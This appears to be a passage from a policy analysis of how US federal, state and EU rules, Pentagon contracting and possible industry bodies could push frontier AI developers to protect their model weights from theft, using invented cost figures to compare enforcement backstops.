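Evidence could settle whether insiders find failures and get them fixed. The Huawei board and GAO both found serious problems, but the organizations that could have fixed them were slow to act. That suggests cleared reviewers need the power to set deadlines or impose penalties, or a direct route to someone who has it. But these are only two cases, and successes may go unnoticed because problems that reviewers fix quietly never make the news.

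A fair test would therefore have to use the classified files. Suppose investigators found 20 serious lapses at developers over ten years. If cleared reviewers had caught 15 and developers had promptly repaired 12 of those, the reviewers would have done most of what the public needed. If developers had repaired only three of the 15, the reviewers would have needed more power. If the reviewers had caught only three lapses, and journalists or former employees had exposed the rest, the case for relying on cleared reviewers would be weak. Congress would have to order agencies and developers to keep the necessary records from the start, because nobody could reliably reconstruct them ten years later.

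## Whether the American threat of regulation is believable

Congress has never required developers to keep such records or to protect their model weights. A developer deciding whether to pay for an isolated network has to guess whether anyone in the United States will eventually force it to. That depends on whether somebody has the legal authority, the political will to use it, enough staff to find weak security, and a chance of acting soon.

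Weakness in any one of these can make the threat weak even when the others are strong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer sees a 50 percent chance that Congress will pass a security mandate, a 40 percent chance that the mandate will then escape a veto, and a 50 percent chance that officials will then enforce it properly. The developer's chance of facing an enforced mandate is only 10 percent (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). In the earlier example, where a mandate would cost $400 million a year, the developer would accept voluntary measures with a net cost of at most $40 million a year.

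### Federal policy since January 2025

President Biden's 2023 order on AI directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report how they protected their model weights. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 directed agencies to identify and undo any actions they had taken under Biden's order that hindered American AI. Congress had never written the reporting requirement into a statute, so a new president could end it without new legislation.

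The administration then turned to state regulation. Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 to remove it. In its AI Action Plan, published later that month, the White House asked agencies to help developers guard against hackers and insiders, but also to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding. In November, Trump urged Republicans to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill (Common Dreams, *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban*, 2025), but that attempt also failed.

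In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. A legislative framework followed in March 2026. It called for Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens" and opposed a new federal body to write AI rules (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). On July 1, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed statement that federal law already displaces some state AI laws.

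| Action | Whom it binds | What it signals to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | Federal agencies | The White House plans no new duties |
| Senate vote, July 2025 | Nobody, but state laws survive | Congress will not block the states without putting something in their place |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Nobody outside the government | Officials want to cooperate on security |
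| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Federal agencies, and indirectly states that want the money | State laws may end up in court |
| Legislative framework, March 2026 | Nobody | The White House would accept a light federal law |
| FTC proposal, July 2026 | Nobody | Courts may hear a new argument against state laws |

None of the executive's actions is a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center arguing that a president cannot "eliminate" state laws. This is true of the order, because the task force still has to persuade a judge.

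Signals from the federal government can still influence states without a court ruling, though. In February 2026, the White House wrote to a Utah legislator that it was "categorically opposed" to the state's frontier AI bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI. Colorado may have had other reasons, but the administration appears to have threatened states in the way that supporters of responsive regulation want it to threaten developers.

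### What state laws require for model weights

California's SB 53, the 2025 transparency law, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan and to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer would therefore not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had quietly copied its model, even if it knew about the theft.

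New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. Like California's maximum, that is far less than the $90 million a year at stake in the earlier examples, though a state could seek more by counting many violations. Neither law specifies which attackers a developer's defenses have to stop, so a developer can comply with both by publishing a modest plan and following it.

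Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. Congress is considering whether to replace all three.

### The FRONTIER Act and its treatment of theft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft AI law in June 2026 and later split it into separate bills. On July 23 they introduced the one that matters most for model weights, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925.

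The bill treats any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. A developer would have to report it within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. Large developers would have to publish a plan that covers the security of their weights, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they do. The bill doesn't say how strong the defenses must be, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for the plans and could use them to specify which kinds of attackers developers must be able to stop.

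Breaking the plan could cost up to $1 million a day, or $365 million for a year-long lapse. On the earlier figures, a developer that expected the maximum penalty would keep its security measures if it thought it had at least a 25 percent chance of being caught (90/365).

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and make the suspension depend on missing security measures. This power would give federal officials the top of the enforcement pyramid, which they now lack. But it is poorly suited to preventing theft, because it covers only a model's development, deployment and internal use, although the bill's definition of catastrophic risk also includes storage. A developer could keep the weights where they were during a suspension, as it could after withdrawing from the European market.

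| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Protecting weights | Reporting a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a plan and follow it | Only if someone dies or is injured |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1 | Much as in California | 72 hours for incidents the law covers |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | In committee | Publish a plan that meets federal minimums, follow it and pay for a yearly audit | 72 hours, with or without injuries |

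Most of the better-known bills address dangers other than the theft of model weights. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes proposals to ban superintelligence, require a kill switch and make developers liable for hacking by their AI agents. A developer could comply with any of these and still have its weights stolen. Cybersecurity Dive describes a House bill that would have the Government Accountability Office audit the protection of model weights. The audit could show Congress how weak that protection is, but the bill would not oblige developers to improve it.

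### From a ceiling to a floor

In return for these duties, the July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. This ban specifically includes state rules on reporting the theft of weights. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets.

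Read literally, the clause might allow a state law that ordered developers to keep their weights on an isolated network, because such a law would not be about transparency, audits or reporting. But the state could not require an outside auditor to check the network. Developers would surely challenge the law, and a court might read the clause more broadly.

On November 19, after the elections, Trahan published an outline of a different clause, a "floor preemption" that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. This affects the strength of the threat, because a developer could welcome a mild federal law under the July text as protection from stricter states, whereas a federal floor would add to what the states can do. But Trahan has not released the full text, and somebody would have to decide which law is more protective when the two are designed differently, for example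 if California required stronger defenses and federal law required faster reports.

The bill could also lose its Republican support over the rewrite. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

### Votes in the new Congress

In the elections of November 3, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, and they take over in January. More than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote. Many were probably thinking of electricity bills, since voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. The poll therefore doesn't show that they want better security for model weights.

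Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to let states keep regulating AI shows that the issue can unite the parties, but senators who agreed on that may disagree about imposing duties on developers. The public is less divided than Congress. A survey cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) found that 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

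Preempting state laws divides the bill's potential supporters. Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Democratic co-chairs of a House AI commission said the June draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. Technology companies want federal rules mainly because they would replace state ones. Setting minimum standards that states could exceed might win back Democrats and Roy, but it might also give companies and the president, who has spent a year fighting state laws, little reason to accept the bill.

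Supporters could avoid a veto by attaching security duties to a bill that Trump needs, such as the yearly defense bill. In November, lawmakers from both parties were trying to do this with chip export restrictions. Weight theft might suit that route better than most AI issues because supporters can present it as a matter of national defense, and Trump's June order listed protection from theft among its aims.

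### Staff, money and the calendar

The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in the autumn. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 1 panel in Washington where a Utah Republican, a technology lobbyist and a privacy advocate disagreed about preemption but all doubted that a comprehensive federal law would come soon. The Republican was not confident of one within 12 months, and the advocate did not expect one. The lobbyist expected some federal action but doubted how comprehensive it would be. Three panelists are too few to support a forecast,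 but their agreement carries some weight because they had little else in common.

If Congress did better than expected and the July text became law on July 1, 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late December to write the rules. Developers would have to publish their plans and start yearly audits by July 2028. The largest developers would also need a licensed body to assess their security at least every six months. That requirement would not apply until a year after the first body got its license, so the assessments might not begin until 2029. By then Trump will have left office, and the models now in training will be old.

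Until that point, the Commerce Secretary would choose the Under Secretary. An administration that opposed a new rulemaking body could appoint someone who would write lenient rules, or leave the office short of staff. The June draft would have given CAISI, the office that tests frontier models, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act gives the new Under Secretary more to do but no dedicated funding beyond registration fees.

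One provision would partly make up for this by letting state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue for the daily fines themselves, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the White House. Democrats won five more of these offices in November. But state attorneys general have no intelligence service and few staff who could judge an isolated network, so they would have to rely heavily on the audits.

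### What the Pentagon did to Anthropic

The White House is reluctant to regulate developers but has been willing to punish one. In March 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two federal laws, which let the government stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic had insisted on limits to how the government could use its models and had spoken publicly about its concerns, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The dispute was unrelated to whether Anthropic protected its weights.

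Anthropic sued over both designations. In August, a federal judge in California threw out one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, might manipulate a product, and the majority held that the government did not have to show bad intent. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice. The Pentagon had skipped procedures the law required before the exclusion, but the court called this harmless (Mondaq, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

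The case is good evidence that the executive can hurt a developer quickly and without new legislation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it needs. The government could arguably also use the law against suppliers with weak security. An intruder able to alter a model's weights would fit the law's wording at least as well as Anthropic's contract terms did, though one who only copied the weights would fit less well, since the government's version would still work as before.

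Someone who wants a security partnership backed by penalties might welcome this power. The government is a large customer, so a developer that might lose its defense business has a reason to listen when officials ask for better access controls. Courts have also been willing to defer to the Pentagon on national security.

But a threat changes behavior only if a developer can avoid the penalty by doing what the government asks, and good security would not have protected Anthropic here. Arbitrary punishment makes a security promise harder to sustain. In the repeated game from earlier, a developer with a discount factor of 0.9 cooperates if the regulator has at least an 11 percent chance of noticing a lapse. If there is also a 10 percent chance each year that an unrelated dispute ends the relationship, the developer's discount factor falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the regulator needs at least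 a 23 percent chance of noticing a lapse ((1 − 0.81) / 0.81).

It may also make developers less candid. Some of the government's evidence came from its own use of Anthropic's model. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the court relied on this. A developer's lawyers could reasonably ask how the government might use a full list of the developer's security weaknesses in a later dispute.

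Anthropic has so far shown no sign of ending its cooperation, and it signed the White House Accord four days after losing in court. This is weak evidence that it is still cooperating fully, because a company in a dispute with the government has a particular reason to appear helpful in public, and outsiders cannot see whether it now tells officials less in private.

The FRONTIER Act would not prevent a repeat of the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. Under the act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary. The Pentagon gave a different reason for excluding Anthropic, so this limit would not have applied.

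### Whether the threat has gone or moved

On one reading, the threat no longer exists. The federal government dropped its only requirement that developers report on weight security, tried repeatedly to stop states from writing their own rules, and chose voluntary agreements with developers. Any new federal law needs either Trump's signature or dozens of Republican votes to override his veto. A developer would have good reason to expect no federal mandate before 2029.

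On the other reading, the threat now comes from the states, Congress and Brussels. Every attempt to get Congress to block state laws has failed, and two of the strongest states will have frontier laws in force by January. Democrats have promised investigations and hold 30 governorships. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for inadequate security since August.

The second reading fits the evidence better for AI regulation in general. The threat has moved, and for weight theft it is also weaker. American developers can expect to publish more and answer more questions about their security, but no American law in force specifies which attackers they must stop, and the FRONTIER Act leaves that to an official whom this administration would appoint. Only the EU combines a security duty with a large fine, and its Code sets no minimum for defenses against state attackers. Developers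 have more reason to fear being caught making a false statement about their security than being required to build an SL5 facility.

Hearings and subpoenas will not do much to separate the readings, because the new majorities will hold them either way. Other events in 2027 would tell more:

| Event | The threat has gone if | The threat has moved if |
|---|---|---|
| New York begins enforcing RAISE | A court suspends the law, or the state never checks a security plan | The state penalizes a developer for ignoring its plan |
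| Trahan reintroduces her bill | It stalls, or loses its provisions on weights | It passes with Republican votes and sets minimum defenses |
| The bill reaches Trump | He vetoes it and Congress cannot override him | He signs it, or it becomes law in a defense bill |
| Courts hear federal challenges to state laws | They accept that existing federal law displaces them | They reject the argument |
| Utah reconsiders its frontier bill | It dies after another White House letter | It passes despite one |
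| The European Commission reviews developers' answers on security | It closes the matter without asking for changes | It orders a developer to strengthen its defenses |

The results could easily be mixed. If Trump vetoed a federal bill while courts upheld the state laws, California and New York would still pose a threat of regulation but the federal government would not. Even a signed federal bill would be weak evidence that the threat is believable if the final text only required developers to describe their security.

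Developers' conduct is the most direct evidence, since a threat is credible only if they believe it. The clearest sign that they do would be a developer introducing an expensive measure, such as an isolated network, earlier than planned and soon after a bill gained the Republican votes it needed, when no dangerous new model or recent incident could explain the timing.

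## Which backstops could keep cooperation going

A backstop is a binding measure that takes effect when voluntary cooperation fails. A developer can bet that Congress won't pass a threatened law, but it has less opportunity to do this if lawmakers or officials have already decided what happens when it breaks its promises.

### Five tests for a backstop

- It takes effect without a new political decision. If Congress or the president has to act after the failure, the developer may expect them to do nothing.
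- Someone can observe its trigger. People can argue for months about whether security is "inadequate", but a penetration test either took place by March 1 or did not.
- Officials can grade its severity, so that they have something to use against a small lapse.
- It works when the facts are secret.
- It does not punish a developer for reporting a breach.

The first test also covers delays by officials. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a House bill from November 2026 that would have NSA review the most powerful models before release. If NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a shortage of reviewers would cancel the duty to wait for review. A sturdier design would keep that duty in place until the government finished its review.

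The second test applies to the choice of companies as well as to the event. Many proposals cover any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that this threshold is hard to define and easy to game. Nobody has settled, for instance, whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate synthetic training data. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The paper suggests covering companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. Spending is easier to check, but this rule would miss a developer that built a dangerous model on a small budget.

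The fifth test limits how harsh a penalty can be after an honest report. A developer that cares only about money will report a breach when:

penalty after reporting ≤ chance of discovery × penalty after discovery

If the full fine is $600 million and the regulator has a 20 percent chance of discovering a breach on its own, the penalty for a breach the developer reports can be at most $120 million, or hiding it would have a lower expected cost. At a 2 percent chance, the limit is $12 million. Quiet thefts of model weights are among the hardest breaches to discover, so a developer that reports one should pay almost nothing for the breach itself.

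### A law that waits for a trigger

Congress could write security duties now and suspend them for any developer that keeps its voluntary promises. An event named in the law, such as a missed penetration test, would bring the duties into force for that developer alone, so the others would not have to fear new duties because a rival lapsed.

American environmental law has a version of this, known as a hammer. In 1984 Congress set dates after which companies could no longer bury untreated hazardous waste, unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards by then. The agency had missed many earlier deadlines, but it met the last of these dates, in May 1990. Industry had a reason to help the agency finish, because a missed deadline would have triggered the ban.

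The obstacles in Congress that make a new mandate hard to pass also make a dormant law hard to repeal. In the last section's invented example, a mandate had a 20 percent chance of becoming law and then a 50 percent chance of proper enforcement, so the developer faced a 10 percent chance of an enforced mandate. Once a dormant law exists, its opponents have to get a repeal through Congress and past the president. If they have the same 20 percent chance of success, the law has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and the developer faces a 40 percent chance of an enforced mandate (0.8 × 0.5).

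But Congress still has to pass the law, and can repeal it before anyone uses it. In 2010 Congress created a board to cut Medicare spending whenever forecasts of its growth exceeded a limit. The forecasts stayed below the limit, nobody was appointed to the board, and Congress abolished it in 2018. A dormant security law could also be repealed before it is used if it needed a new office to trigger it. Giving that job to people who are already at work would be safer. For example, the law could require outside testers to notify the regulator whenever a developer cancels a test.

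### Security conditions in government contracts

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, orders the Secretary of Defense to write a framework for protecting AI systems and to change the contracting rules so that the Pentagon's AI suppliers have to follow it. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), lists model weights among the things to protect. For the most capable systems, it calls for protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems, which is more than any state law requires.

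The section is weaker on timing and coverage. It sets no deadline for the framework or the new contracting rules. The Secretary only had to send Congress a status update within 180 days, by mid-June 2026, and neither the update nor a finished framework appears to be public. The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The duties apply to systems the department has acquired, so they normally wouldn't cover a developer's newest model while the developer is still testing it.

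According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, the framework is supposed to build on CMMC, the certification program for defense contractors. But on July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments that were due to begin that November. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* reports that program managers may now ask contractors only to assess themselves, although the government will still check a few. The security duties and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents remain. According to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, officials wanted to spare small businesses, some of which faced costs of nearly $600,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. In late October a task force was still outlining ways to fix the program, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

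The suspension shows a weakness of contract conditions on the first test. The Pentagon can drop them as easily as it can impose them, without a new vote in Congress.

S. 5601, a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would make AI suppliers disclose more to the Pentagon. It would cover companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that suppliers would have to disclose who has access to their weights, report a theft within 72 hours and certify every 90 days that their information is still accurate. But the bill offers only voluntary guidance on reducing insider threats and sets no minimum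 for a supplier's defenses.

The Pentagon could also copy an enforcement procedure it already has. Its new rules against political bias in AI models give a supplier 15 business days to answer a written notice of a suspected violation, and the department can use contract remedies if the supplier does not fix the problem (MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*). The government's civilian purchasing agency has had its own AI clause since October 19, but the rules described in Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) mainly protect the government's data.

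None of this affects a developer that does not sell to the government. The Pentagon made agreements with eight technology companies in May 2026 and left out Anthropic. Contracts may also be too small to keep a developer from dropping the security package. In 2025 the Pentagon announced AI contracts worth up to $200 million each. At a 30 percent profit margin, losing one would cost a developer at most $60 million, less than the $90 million a year it saves by dropping the package in the earlier examples. The loss would be larger if other agencies and contractors stopped buying too.

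### Help that the government can take back

Officials could penalize a careless developer by withdrawing government help, such as threat warnings, but this would make a theft more likely. Suppose the warnings lower the yearly chance of theft from 5 to 4 percent, and a theft again costs the developer $2 billion and society as a whole $20 billion. Withdrawing the warnings would cost the developer an expected $20 million a year and society as a whole $200 million. The penalty would be too small to change the developer's mind, and the public would bear most of the cost.

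Since 2001, companies that secure their supply chains have been able to join an American customs partnership whose members' cargo gets fewer inspections. A company that falls short can lose this privilege, and officials then inspect its cargo more often. This is a better kind of benefit to withdraw, because withdrawing it adds security instead of reducing it. A weight-security regulator could likewise inspect cooperative developers less often and resume frequent inspections if one stopped cooperating, but it would first need a legal right to inspect them.

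Access to computer chips is a more powerful benefit. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that only developers that accept government oversight should be allowed to accumulate the advanced chips that frontier training requires. Many steps in the chips' supply chain each depend on one to three companies, which makes the supply easier to control. Withholding chips doesn't weaken a developer's defenses, but it works slowly because the developer keeps the chips it already has. American export controls apply to chips sent abroad, so restricting access to them at home would probably require a new law. The proposal also assumes that the best models will continue to need enormous amounts of computing.

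Some benefits of cooperation can disappear even if every developer cooperates. A 2015 law protects companies from liability when they share information about cyberattacks, and the companies that share most openly would lose the most if it lapsed. Congress has extended the law only until December 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House put a longer extension in its defense bill for fiscal year 2027, but in mid-November Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described that bill's future as uncertain.

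### An industry body with a public regulator above it

American stockbrokers answer to a private organization, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nearly every firm that trades for the public has to join. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA also requires firms to report serious violations within 30 days of concluding that they happened. It may reduce the penalty for firms that come forward early and repair the damage.

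A similar body for frontier developers could hire specialists at industry salaries and collect its budget from members. Like INPO in the nuclear industry, it would have a public regulator behind it, but it could also impose penalties itself. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a body like FINRA to vet the safety of AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Jay Clayton, who leads the president's AI task force, knows the arrangement well from chairing the SEC. The task force is due to report around the start of February 2027. But Clayton has argued that existing consumer-protection and liability laws can deal with harm from AI (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*), so he may not recommend a new body.

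Members could capture an industry self-regulatory body, since they pay for it and employ most of the experts it might hire. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts a narrow role for industry bodies but does not think they can replace public oversight. FINRA's record gives some reason for concern, since a review it commissioned in 2009 found that it had missed repeated warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion fraud. The SEC had suspected Stanford since 1997 and also failed to stop him, so public oversight does not always make up for a private regulator's failures.

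Penalties can also take time. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. A body for AI developers would have to plan for that delay.

### European and state law

European and state laws are already in force, and floor preemption would leave the stronger state rules in place. But their security goals may be unsuitable, since neither the European Code nor California's law sets a minimum for defenses against foreign states. European officials also have less access than American agencies to intelligence about who is trying to steal from an American company. Brundage would rather have federal rules than rely heavily on the EU to govern American developers, but also wants several independent sources of pressure, including insurers, investors and the rules for buying restricted chips. If one of them sets a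 weak goal or stops applying pressure, the others may still hold a developer to its promises.

### How the designs compare

| Design | No new political decision | Observable trigger | Graded severity | Works with secret facts | Safe to report a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant law | Yes, once Congress has passed it | Yes, if the trigger is a missed test or report | Yes, if Congress writes in several steps | Yes, because the trigger need not reveal the findings | Only if the law protects reports |
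| Contract conditions | Partly: the Pentagon can suspend them | Partly: it relies on the supplier's certificates | Yes, from a notice to termination | Yes, with cleared officials | Uncertain: a report could cost the contract |
| Withdrawn help | Partly: an agency has to decide to act | Only if the agency takes part in the tests | Yes, if there are several benefits | Yes | No, if a report leads to less help |
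| Industry body | Yes, once Congress has created it | Yes, through its own examiners | Yes | Partly: its staff would need clearances | Yes, if it rewards early reports |
| EU law | Yes | Partly: it relies on developers' reports | Yes | Partly: developers may redact some facts | Partly: cooperation can reduce a fine |
| State law | Yes | Partly: it relies on published plans | Weakly, because the fines are small | Partly: developers may redact some facts | Uncertain |

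A dormant law and an industry body would be the best backstops, but neither exists and both would need Congress to act. The backstops available now depend more on what developers choose to disclose.

### When the leading developer cancels its tests

Suppose the leading developer has promised an outside penetration test before each release. The test and the repairs that follow usually take three months. On March 1 the developer cancels the test and moves its next release from September 1 to June 1. If each month is worth $100 million to the developer, it gains $300 million. The table shows what might happen under each design, with invented dates for designs that do not exist yet.

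| Design | Who learns of it, and when | What happens next | Position on June 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant law | The regulator, on March 2, from the tester's notice | The developer has two weeks to rebook; on March 16 the law blocks the release until it passes a test | No release without a test |
| Contract conditions, if S. 5601 were law | The Pentagon, by May 2, if the last certificate was dated February 1 | A written notice, with an answer due around May 24 | The contract is at risk, but the release goes ahead |
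| Withdrawn help | An agency, on March 1, if its own staff were due to take part; otherwise perhaps nobody | The agency holds back new chips within weeks | The release goes ahead, and the next model may suffer |
| Industry body | Its examiners, within a week, from the tester | A visit, a hearing and an order in April, then an appeal to the public regulator | The release waits, unless the regulator pauses the order |
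| EU law | The AI Office, in early March if the developer changes its security framework; otherwise perhaps at release | Talks, then a formal request for information | Probably still exchanging letters |
| California law | The public, by March 31, if the published plan had promised the test | The developer publishes its new plan and its reasons | The release goes ahead, probably without a fine |

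The contract route depends partly on lucky timing. If the developer had signed its last certificate on February 28, the next would not be due until May 29, and the developer's 15 business days to answer a notice would end after the release. California's law would make the change public fairly quickly, but a developer can avoid breaking its plan by rewriting it.

Blocking the release works better here than a fine. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day, so even the maximum fine from March 16 to June 1 would total $77 million and leave the developer $223 million ahead. A block takes away the three months themselves. To protect the weights too, the order would have to restrict access to them until the test was over.

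If an industry body handled this case, it might be too harsh, because competitors would be glad to see the leader held back. The usual worry about capture is that such a body would be too lenient. The public regulator would need to check that the body had treated other members' missed tests the same way.

A developer might also have an innocent reason to miss a test. If the testers fell ill, the developer's head of security should be able to tell the regulator before the deadline and get a new date without a penalty. But the regulator would have good reason to refuse a third postponement requested shortly before a release.

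A cleverer developer could avoid all the triggers in the table without cancelling the test. It could hire a friendly company for a week, let it examine a few harmless systems and report that the test had taken place. To prevent this, the regulator or the industry body would have to choose the testers, or at least set how long they work and which systems they attack.
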